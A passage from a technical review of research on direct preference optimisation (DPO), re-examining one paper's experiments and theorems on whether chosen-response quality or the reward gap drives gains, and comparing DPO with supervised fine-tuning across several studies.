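| LG-HQ | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| LG-LQ | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| SG-HQ | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| SG-LQ | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| LG-HQ-inv | −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
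| SG-HQ-inv | −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |

They draw six comparisons from these datasets. The last column below divides the change in LC-AE2 by the change in whichever quantity moved:

| Comparison | Change in chosen score | Change in gap | Change in LC-AE2 | LC-AE2 per reward point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG-LQ to LG-HQ | +2.17 | +0.09 | +8.7 | 4.0 (chosen quality) |
| SG-LQ to SG-HQ | +3.03 | −0.15 | +7.1 | 2.3 (chosen quality) |
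| SG-HQ to LG-HQ | +0.58 | +2.20 | +4.6 | both changed |
| SG-LQ to LG-LQ | +1.44 | +1.96 | +3.0 | both changed |
| LG-HQ-inv to LG-HQ | 0 | +1.62 | +1.4 | 0.9 (gap) |
| SG-HQ to SG-HQ-inv | 0 | +3.17 | +0.8 | 0.25 (gap) |

Better chosen responses add 8.7 and 7.1 points of LC-AE2 when the gap is nearly constant, while a wider gap adds 1.4 and 0.8 points when the chosen responses are identical. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the quality view, and it is fairly convincing on LC-AE2.

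The two comparisons in the middle are mislabelled. Pan and colleagues attribute the gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to a wider gap with chosen quality held constant, but the chosen responses in the large-gap datasets are also better, by 0.58 and 1.44 points. In the recombined data, replacing only the chosen responses in SG-HQ gives LG-HQ-inv and adds 3.2 of the 4.6 points. Replacing the rejected responses as well gives LG-HQ and adds the other 1.4. More than two thirds of the 4.6-point gain therefore came from the chosen responses. The mislabelling overstates the gap's importance, so correcting it strengthens the paper's argument.

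The same method shows that better rejected responses do not explain the fixed-gap results, at least between SG-LQ and SG-HQ. Replacing only the chosen responses adds 7.9 points, and then replacing the rejected responses with better ones lowers the score by 0.8.

On the other benchmarks, improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant adds 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU, 1.9 to 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K. Widening the gap with identical chosen responses adds 0.2 on MMLU and less than a point on IFEval, but lowers GSM8K by 0.1 to 0.3. Across the six datasets, improving chosen quality therefore helps more than widening the gap on every benchmark in the table, whereas the UltraFeedback tiers gave a mixed result.

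### What a per-point effect assumes

Raising chosen quality by one reward-model point adds 2.3 to 4.0 points of LC-AE2 when the gap is fixed, while widening the gap by one point adds about 0.25 to 0.9 when chosen quality is fixed. The UltraFeedback tiers give estimates close to these ranges, 2.15 for chosen quality and 0.55 for the gap. Per point, chosen quality therefore has between three and sixteen times as much effect as the gap.

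A developer can't use that ratio to decide what to spend money on, because better chosen responses require a stronger model, more samples or skilled people, while worse rejected responses are easy to find. Using the worst tier of rejected responses instead of the high tier raised LC-AE2 by 2.9 points, and those responses were already in the pool.

The per-point figures also hold only if a one-point change has the same effect anywhere on the scale and a dataset's average scores capture everything relevant about it. A linear least-squares fit to all six datasets gives 3.0 points per point of chosen quality and 0.1 per point of gap, but it misses individual results by up to 1.5 points, which is more than either measured gap effect.

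Comparing datasets from the two sets of experiments casts more doubt on these assumptions. The pairs of best and medium responses have a mean gap of 3.25, close to the 3.54 of LG-HQ, and their chosen responses score 2.05 points higher. If each reward point added 2.3 to 4.0 points of LC-AE2, the model trained on these pairs should score about 5 to 8 points higher than the one trained on LG-HQ. It scores only 1.2 points higher, and it does slightly worse on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. Improving the chosen responses may bring diminishing returns, or the reward model may have overrated the pooled responses from other models relative to their value for training. The prompts may also differ somewhat.

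Open Assistant 2 shows that the average score alone is a poor predictor of performance. Its best chosen responses have a mean score of −3.00, practically the same as in LG-HQ, and pairing them with the worst responses gives a wider gap. Yet the trained model scores 20.9 on LC-AE2, compared with 33.0 for LG-HQ. Scores on different prompts aren't strictly comparable, and UltraFeedback has nine times as many prompts. Still, this 12-point difference is larger than any effect of chosen quality in the fixed-gap experiments.

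### Mixing in the trained model's own answers

Pan and colleagues also tested whether on-policy responses help. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. If this response outscored the existing chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response.

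| Mean chosen score, as labelled | On-policy share | LC-AE2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 63.2 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 61.3 | 76.3 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

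On-policy responses raise LC-AE2 scores by almost 5 points when the chosen responses are good, but by less than 2 when they are poor. Pan and colleagues infer that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good chosen responses but can't compensate for poor ones.

The baseline for the poorer data looks wrong, however. Its results match those for low and worst responses on all five benchmarks, but −4.18 is the mean score of the medium tier. If the mixtures were built on medium responses, the correct baseline is 26.7, and the gains fall from 1.9 and 1.6 points to 1.0 and 0.7. This would sharpen the contrast with the good data.

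The procedure can change the chosen response, the rejected response and the gap at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the gain. But when the chosen response is already very good, the model's own answer will usually be the rejected one. Altering a tenth of the pairs raised LC-AE2 by 4.9 points, compared with 2.9 points from moving every rejected response from the high tier to the worst. The source of a rejected response may matter even when its score doesn't matter much.

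### Experiments in which the gap mattered more

Other researchers report gains from wide or moderately wide gaps. If the chosen responses in those experiments also improved, Pan and colleagues could attribute the gains to chosen quality.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) ran one comparison that kept the chosen responses the same and varied the rejected ones. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and chose the one with the highest reward. They rejected either the one with the lowest reward or a random one of the other 15. If the rewards are normally distributed, the mean reward gap is about 3.5 standard deviations in the first case and 1.9 in the second. They tested the models on an earlier version of AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

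| Prompts | Rejected response | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (SFT model) | (SFT model) | 5.12 | 60.2 ± 2.8 |
| Anthropic HH | Worst of 16 | 5.34 | 72.5 ± 2.6 |
| Anthropic HH | Random | 5.07 | 70.0 ± 2.6 |
| WebGPT | Worst of 16 | 5.24 | 69.2 ± 2.7 |
| WebGPT | Random | 5.04 | 69.9 ± 2.7 |

Pan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the rejected response makes little difference. The AlpacaEval results are consistent with this, since the differences are within one standard error. But on MT-Bench, rejecting the worst response beats rejecting a random one on both sets of prompts, and the models trained with random rejected responses score slightly below the SFT model. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random pick is sometimes a good response, which makes training noisy. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and they give no standard errors for it, so this is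 weak evidence that the gap matters.

Their own method keeps every pair of responses whose reward gap exceeds a threshold. It often beats choosing the best response and rejecting the worst, but it usually trains on more pairs, and its chosen responses aren't always the best available. One version on the WebGPT prompts had almost as many pairs as prompts (11,458 and 12,193). It tied with the best-versus-worst method on MT-Bench and led by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval, which is about one standard error of the difference.

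The clearest counterexample is in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, which built preference pairs from 200 responses per prompt sampled from the model being trained. With the chosen response fixed at two standard deviations above the mean reward, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 34.63% on LC-AE2 when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, and 48.18% when it was two standard deviations below. The chosen responses were the same in both cases, so their quality can't explain the 13.6-point difference.

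Converting the gap effect to standard deviations allows a rough comparison with the UltraFeedback tiers. If Pan and colleagues' five responses per prompt behaved like five draws from a normal distribution, the best and worst would be 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so one standard deviation would be about 3.3 reward points. Their gap effect of 0.55 LC-AE2 points per reward point would then be about 1.8 points per standard deviation, compared with 4.5 in *Finding the Sweet Spot*.

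A likely reason for the difference is who wrote the chosen responses. A model trained on its own answers already assigns them a reasonable probability, so it gains less from copying even the best answers and depends more on learning what separates them from the rest. Chosen responses from a stronger model give it something new to learn by copying.

A wider reward gap doesn't always help, even with on-policy data. The usual method of choosing the highest-reward sample and rejecting the lowest did worse as the number of samples grew, and with 400 samples per prompt it reached 42.0% on LC-AE2. Choosing the best of 400 but rejecting the worst of only five narrowed the gap and raised the result to 49.1%. Pairs with the most extreme rejected response also had the lowest training loss, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting. The choice of rejected response therefore mattered a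 lot here, and the most effective one scored well below the chosen response but above the worst available.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, also hold chosen quality fixed, but they do it by editing the prompts. Each prompt contains several constraints, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. If the intended chosen response breaks a constraint, they rewrite the prompt to ask for the opposite. For example, a response that exceeds a 200-word limit becomes correct once the prompt asks for at least 200 words. Every chosen response then satisfies its whole prompt, at least in principle, and the gap is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ.

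They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 pairs with each size of gap. SysBench and Multi-IF both test whether a model keeps to instructions over several turns of conversation:

| Gap in constraints | SysBench, constraints met | SysBench, prompts fully met | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 | 61.3 |

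Huang and colleagues report that wider gaps consistently helped. On SysBench, nearly all of the gain comes as the gap widens from one constraint to two, while on Multi-IF most of it comes after two. Every chosen response nominally satisfies all of its constraints, so better chosen responses are not an obvious explanation. However, the responses could still differ in other aspects of quality, and a manual check of 500 rewritten constraints found 8.4% unacceptable and another 2.4% impossible to reverse. The loss function also requires a larger margin between the two responses when the gap is wider, so the experiment doesn't test plain DPO.

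They attribute the result to labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response met each constraint, and one wrong judgement can erase or reverse the preference in a pair that differs on a single constraint, but not in one that differs on three. A wide gap may therefore help both by making the label more likely to be right and by providing a more informative contrast. The same would apply to any dataset labelled by a fallible reward model, including Pan and colleagues' datasets with a mean gap of 1.34.

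### One model, one scorer and strong chosen responses

Pan and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and used the same reward model to sort every response. Chosen quality has by far its largest effect on LC-AE2, the benchmark most likely to share the reward model's biases. The effect is smaller on the benchmarks that check answers against a fixed rule or key, and it nearly disappears in some of the UltraFeedback comparisons.

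Their tables also give no score for the SFT model's own answers, so we can't tell which chosen responses were better than what the model could already write. Even SG-LQ, whose chosen responses have a mean score of −6.59, raised LC-AE2 from 12.7 to 21.3, although IFEval fell by two points. Those responses might be worse than the model's usual answers, in which case the improvement came from the contrast, or they might still be better.

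The best responses probably came mostly from models stronger than the trained one, since GPT-4 and other large models contributed to the pool. If the trained model were mainly imitating those stronger models, chosen quality would be expected to have a large effect. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone should then work about as well as DPO, and Pan and colleagues argue that it does under certain conditions.

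## When DPO reduces to imitation: the mathematics and its test

To support their experiments, Pan and colleagues derive the distribution of responses that minimises the DPO loss. They argue that DPO becomes nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses when the model being trained writes the rejected ones. From this they conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Their formula for the minimum is correct under its assumptions, but it allows a trained model to produce responses much better than the chosen ones.

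### The distribution that minimises the loss

Take a single prompt and imagine endlessly many preference pairs for it. Let $w(y)$ be the share of the chosen responses that are $y$, and $l(y)$ the share of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues assume that each pair combines an independent draw from $w$ with an independent draw from $l$. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the model that minimises the DPO loss:

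$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by a constant, so that the probabilities sum to one. Pan and colleagues prove the theorem by differentiating the loss. It is easier to see why it holds by comparing two responses, A and B:

1. Pairs with A chosen and B rejected occur with frequency $w(A)\,l(B)$, and the reverse pairs with frequency $w(B)\,l(A)$. Among pairs made up of these two responses, the odds in favour of A are the ratio of the two frequencies.
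2. DPO uses $\sigma(\beta(s_A - s_B))$ as its predicted probability that A is the chosen one, where $s$ is the shift in a response's log-probability since training began. The predicted odds are therefore $e^{\beta(s_A - s_B)}$, and the average loss is lowest when they equal the actual odds.
3. Taking logarithms of both gives $\beta(s_A - s_B) = \log\frac{w(A)}{l(A)} - \log\frac{w(B)}{l(B)}$.
4. Setting $s_y$ to $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}$ plus a constant satisfies this equation for every two responses at once. Since $s_y$ is the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model, the formula follows.

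Independence matters only in steps 1 and 3. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, prove a version without it, in which the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy equals their ratio under the reference model times the odds of winning raised to the power $1/\beta$. Their proof relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Pan and colleagues count it as an advantage that their own formula does not, but their independence assumption implies that model, because independent draws always produce data that fit it, with $\log(w/l)$ as the reward.

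The independence assumption fits a generator pair well, because each model writes its response without access to the other's. It does not fit data labelled by a reward model. If A is always chosen over B because it scores higher, the odds of A being chosen are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as training pushes the two further apart. Pan and colleagues sorted the responses in their own experiments by score, so the theorem doesn't strictly describe those experiments.

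The theorem also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, that training reaches the minimum, and that the data cover all the responses of interest. Real datasets usually have one pair per prompt, which constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the DPO loss leaves the optimal model undefined when there are too few constraints.

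Even with unlimited data, a real training run would probably stop far from the optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so at the optimum a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes 1,024 times as likely, relative to one equally common in both. Pan and colleagues train for only two epochs at a low learning rate. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its endpoint.

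They point out that the same distribution maximises the average of $\log(w/l)$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. DPO thus rewards a response for being more typical of the chosen set than of the rejected set, whether or not it is good.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with quality 0, 1 and 2. The reference model generates them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so its average quality is 1.1. Among the chosen responses, their shares are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 1.0. Among the rejected responses, their shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.6, so both sets are worse on average than what the model already generates.

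The ratios $w/l$ are 0.6, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying the reference probabilities by these ratios gives 0.12, 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing these products by their sum, 1.52, gives the optimum in the third row of the table.

| Model | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
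| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.51 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| DPO, rejected from reference, $\beta = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| DPO, rejected from reference, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

SFT makes the model slightly worse because the chosen responses it imitates come from a slightly worse source. DPO uses the same chosen responses but improves the model a lot, because the best response is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model under DPO would write the best response more than 99.99% of the time.

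If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the reference model cancels out of the formula and leaves exactly the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues offer this case as support for their limit. But their own experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, and when $\beta$ is below 1 the reference model no longer cancels. The optimum then exaggerates the differences between the chosen responses and the reference model's. In the example, the chosen set has more responses of quality 0 than the reference model produces, so the mean falls to 0.86 at $\beta = 0.5$. If the chosen responses were better, with shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at qualities 0, 1 and 2, the same exaggeration would raise the mean from 1.4 in the chosen set to 1.65 at the optimum.

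The formula therefore sets no general ceiling on average quality, but it does limit which responses the model can learn to favour. A response that appears only among the rejected ones gets zero probability, and the formula is undefined for one that appears in neither set. At best, the model learns to write the highest-quality chosen response every time.

The formula also does not give the chosen responses a larger role than the rejected ones, since $\log(w/l) = \log w - \log l$. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar results if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. This is reasonable when the choice is between bad rejected responses and terrible ones. But in the example, replacing the weak rejected responses with responses from the reference model lowers the optimum at $\beta = 1$ from 1.51 to 1.00, with no change to the chosen responses.

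The example favours DPO in that the ratio $w/l$ rises with quality. If the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones mainly in length or tone, DPO would amplify that difference instead of quality.

### Responses missing from the data

Pan and colleagues also claim, in Theorem 4.1, that a DPO training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. They infer that DPO can make excellent responses more likely only if the dataset contains them.

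The proof begins with an update to the network's parameters, but then treats each response's log-ratio as a separate number that training can adjust without affecting the others. This would suit a lookup table with one entry per response, though even then the result is not exact, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.4, the rejected one 0.1, and a response missing from the data 0.5. If training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1, rescaling the total to one reduces the missing response's probability to 0.48. The effect would be negligible for responses as long as a paragraph.

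The more serious problem is that a language model computes every probability from the same weights. With learning rate $\alpha$, one training step on a pair changes the log-probability of some other response $z$ by approximately

$$\alpha\beta k\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This is zero only if the gradient for $z$ is orthogonal to the difference between the other two gradients. If raising the probability of $z$ requires much the same weight changes as favouring the chosen response over the rejected one, then $z$ gains probability even though it is not in the data. DPO is useful only if this happens. LC-AE2 tests models on its own prompts, and Pan and colleagues' best result there is slightly more than three times the SFT model's score. If Theorem 4.1 applied to language models, training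 on other prompts couldn't have had that effect.

In a conference talk, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2026) reported that DPO can also make a model with shared parameters worse than it was before training, and can even reverse the order of preference between responses.

A weaker version of Theorem 4.1 holds for language models. Nothing in the DPO loss directly raises the probability of a response missing from the data, so any increase has to come through what that response has in common with responses in the data. Experiments are needed to determine how much a model can gain this way.

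### When the model writes the rejected responses

The closest link to SFT comes from a setup that Pan and colleagues call online DPO. The chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as people or a stronger model, while the current model writes a fresh rejected response at each step. Theorem 4.5 describes the gradient in this setup, and the derivation has four steps:

1. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $k$ in the DPO gradient is close to one half for every pair.
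2. With a constant weight, the pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average. Each push lowers the probability of the sampled response and raises that of others. Since the model samples each response with its own probability, the average push is
$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$
3. Only the push towards the chosen responses remains, which is $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient.
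4. A more precise value of the weight is $k \approx \frac12 + \frac{\beta}{4}(s_l - s_w)$. The extra term for the rejected responses no longer cancels, and it pulls the model back towards the reference.

Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

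The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average log-ratio $s$ over the model's own responses.

The result requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent given the prompt, and the rejected ones to come from the current model, not an old copy. It also requires $\beta(s_l - s_w)$ to be close to zero, which a small $\beta$ alone does not guarantee. At $\beta = 0.1$, if $s_w$ exceeds $s_l$ by 10, as in the worked table in the first section, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. If $s_w$ exceeds $s_l$ by 30, the true weight is 0.05 and the approximation gives −0.25, which would reverse the direction of training.

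The theorem doesn't require the chosen responses to be good. If the model's own answer is better than the chosen one, online DPO still uses it as the rejected response and trains the model to imitate the worse one.

Pan and colleagues also drop a term that is as large as one they keep. The correction in step 4 also changes the weight on the chosen responses, and this change is proportional to $\beta^2$, like the pull towards the reference model. Early in training, the change should weaken the SFT part, because the first steps raise the log-probability of the chosen responses directly and so reduce their weight. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that it probably strengthens the SFT part.

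Theorem 4.3 shows how much the dropped term matters. Setting $l$ equal to the trained model itself gives the point at which online DPO stops changing the model:

$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;w(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the chosen distribution and the reference model. For small $\beta$, it is about twice as far from the chosen distribution, towards the reference, as the approximate loss implies. It is still close to the chosen distribution, so the main conclusion holds. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, online DPO ends at a mean quality of 1.01, compared with 1.0 for the chosen responses.

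This result requires rejected responses sampled from the current model during training. If they came from the frozen reference model, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would have a mean below 0.1, because DPO would keep exaggerating the excess of poor responses among the chosen. With fresh samples, the rejected responses come to resemble the chosen ones as the model learns, and the contrast disappears. Online DPO is therefore close to imitation by construction, and the theorem does not extend to ordinary DPO, where the rejected responses stay fixed.

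### SFT, online DPO and offline DPO compared

Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on the model from their other experiments, using the best tier of responses as the chosen ones. They compared further SFT on those responses with online DPO. The table also includes their results for ordinary, offline DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst tier as the rejected ones.

| Prompts | Training | LC-AE2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
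|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Offline DPO | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
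| Open Assistant 2 | Offline DPO | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |

Online DPO and continued SFT give very similar results, as the theorem predicts. The largest difference is 1.8 points on LC-AE2 with UltraFeedback, which could be noise, and the others are all below one point. Online DPO is ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may have a small real advantage.

With UltraFeedback data, offline DPO raises the LC-AE2 score by 23.8 points, only slightly more than the 23.1 points from continued SFT. This strongly supports the quality view on that benchmark, because SFT achieves nearly all of the improvement without using the rejected responses. The gap is larger with Open Assistant 2, where SFT raises the score by 6.0 points and DPO by 8.2.

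The results differ on the other benchmarks. On UltraFeedback, SFT slightly lowers the model's MMLU and IFEval scores, while offline DPO raises them by 2.7 and 3.1 points. Offline DPO also beats SFT by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA. On Open Assistant 2, its lead over SFT is smaller, at 2.4 points on MMLU, 0.8 on IFEval and 1.5 on TruthfulQA, and it scores slightly below SFT on GSM8K.

Part of the gap between SFT and offline DPO could come from the training settings. Pan and colleagues used a peak learning rate for SFT twice as high as for DPO, and too high a rate can make a model forget what it knew. But they list a single set of hyperparameters for all their DPO experiments, so online and offline DPO share a learning rate and a $\beta$. The two also share the chosen responses but differ in the rejected ones. With UltraFeedback, online DPO still scores 2.8 points lower than offline DPO on MMLU,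 2.9 lower on IFEval and 4.2 lower on TruthfulQA. The most natural explanation is that the model learned something from the worst-tier responses that it could not learn from its own samples.

The quality of the rejected responses also seems to matter. When offline DPO on UltraFeedback uses high-tier responses as the rejected ones instead of the worst responses, its lead over online DPO shrinks to 0.5 points on MMLU, 1.5 on IFEval and 0.7 on TruthfulQA. On LC-AE2 it scores 33.6, 2.2 points below continued SFT. Lowering the probability of responses that are nearly as good as the chosen ones may hurt performance on that benchmark more than the contrast helps.

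Pan and colleagues take the match between SFT and online DPO as evidence that the chosen responses provide almost all of DPO's training signal. That is a fair description of online DPO, but their results suggest that in ordinary DPO, most of the LC-AE2 gain comes from imitation and much of the gain on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA comes from the contrast. These results are from one model, and the MMLU difference is the most reliable because MMLU has by far the most questions.

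### Which rejected responses would be ideal

In online DPO, the model being trained supplies the rejected responses. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses the case where the reference model supplies the chosen responses. This is roughly the situation when developers fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before running DPO, as they often do. The model would learn nothing from further SFT on those responses, so any improvement has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

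Let $\pi^*$ be the target, the model that developers would like to end up with. Won and colleagues define the differential information between the reference and the target as a distribution proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. It puts most weight on the responses that the target favours more than the reference does. If the target is a safer version of the reference model, for example, these are the safe responses. They prove that DPO recovers the target when the preferences encode this information, and they derive the distribution from which the rejected responses should come:

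$$l(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting $w = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \pi^*$ in Theorem 4.3 and solving for $l$ gives the same expression. So we can also use the formula from which Pan and colleagues infer a limit on DPO to work out how to get past that limit.

The reference model in the example has a mean quality of 1.1, and a target with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 has a mean of 1.4. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal rejected responses have shares of 0.33, 0.52 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.82. Training on these and on chosen responses that average 1.1 raises the model's mean to 1.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal rejected mean is 1.07, only 0.03 below the chosen mean. Any larger difference in the same direction would move the optimum past the target.

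Won and colleagues argue that the right rejected responses depend on the change one wants training to make. They reject both the practice of making the quality gap as wide as possible and the preference for pairs with minimal differences. Their argument could help explain why *Finding the Sweet Spot* got its best results with rejected responses that were clearly worse than the chosen ones but not the worst available. That link is speculative, because the theory describes fully converged training, and no real run converges fully at $\beta = 0.1$.

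The formula is also hard to use in practice, because a developer would already need the target model to compute the ideal rejected distribution. Won and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic problem in which each response had its own adjustable number, so the assumptions held by design. DPO came closer to the target than four other training objectives did.

They also trained Mistral 7B on two instruction datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, with and without the reference model in the DPO loss. Training with the reference model led to higher reward-model scores, which is a reason to keep the log-ratio in the loss. But the experiment did not vary the rejected responses, so whether the ideal distribution would help a real language model remains untested.

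## Other tests of fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone

Researchers have compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses since the method appeared. Rafailov and colleagues called this baseline Preferred-FT and found that DPO did better on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. For the dialogue task, however, they had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they first trained one on the chosen responses, as in Preferred-FT, and then ran DPO on it. The dialogue result therefore shows that DPO can improve a model already fine-tuned on the chosen responses, but it does not show that DPO can replace that fine-tuning.

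In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that lowering the probability of bad responses helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. Sampling new responses from the model during training had a separate benefit.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test gives SFT and DPO the same starting checkpoint, prompts and chosen responses. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a study of how to divide resources between SFT and preference tuning, uses offline methods partly so that the data are identical in every run. Even with the same data, DPO uses more compute, because it processes two responses for each one that SFT processes and also needs the reference model's probabilities for both.

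Each method also needs its own learning rate. A rate that works for SFT may be too high for DPO, so using the same rate for both can favour one method even though it looks neutral.

The result also depends on whether the chosen responses are better than the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues used strong chosen responses, and SFT on them achieved most of DPO's gain on LC-AE2. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of language models, SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, while DPO on the same pairs improved it. The results are compatible because Pan and colleagues' model could still improve by copying the chosen responses, while the Olmo 3 model apparently could not.

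### An instruction-following test that SFT won

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, report a case where DPO did worse than SFT. They built a harder version of IFEval by writing nine variants of each of its 541 prompts. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it satisfies the original and all nine variants.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,600 similar prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, wrote 16 responses to each, and a program checked whether each response met the constraints. One that passed became the chosen response. The rejected response was a random one that failed or, if none failed, the longest one.

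After 200 steps of SFT, the model scored above 45%. DPO scored lower, though Dong and colleagues show its results only as a curve. They suspect the rejected responses were the problem. A response that fails one constraint may satisfy several others, and penalising the whole response could also discourage the parts that were right.

The longest-response rule may have done more damage. Llama 3.3 70B satisfies 92% of the original IFEval prompts. If each of its 16 samples on a training prompt had an independent 92% chance of passing, all 16 would pass for about a quarter of the prompts. The real share is probably much higher, because failures cluster on difficult prompts. The model passes all ten versions of a prompt 71% of the time, compared with about 43% if failures were independent. When all 16 samples pass, both responses in the pair are correct and the chosen one is preferred only because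 it is shorter, which is poor training for a benchmark where some prompts ask for at least 400 words.

The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same prompts and source of good responses. But they also used the same learning rate, 0.00005, which Dong and colleagues did not tune separately for DPO. They call the experiment exploratory and draw no conclusion about which method is better in general. The chosen responses came from a stronger model and had passed a check, so the model could learn a lot from SFT on them. The experiment does show that adding a rejected response can make the result worse if the developer picks it badly.

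### A small model with two possible answers

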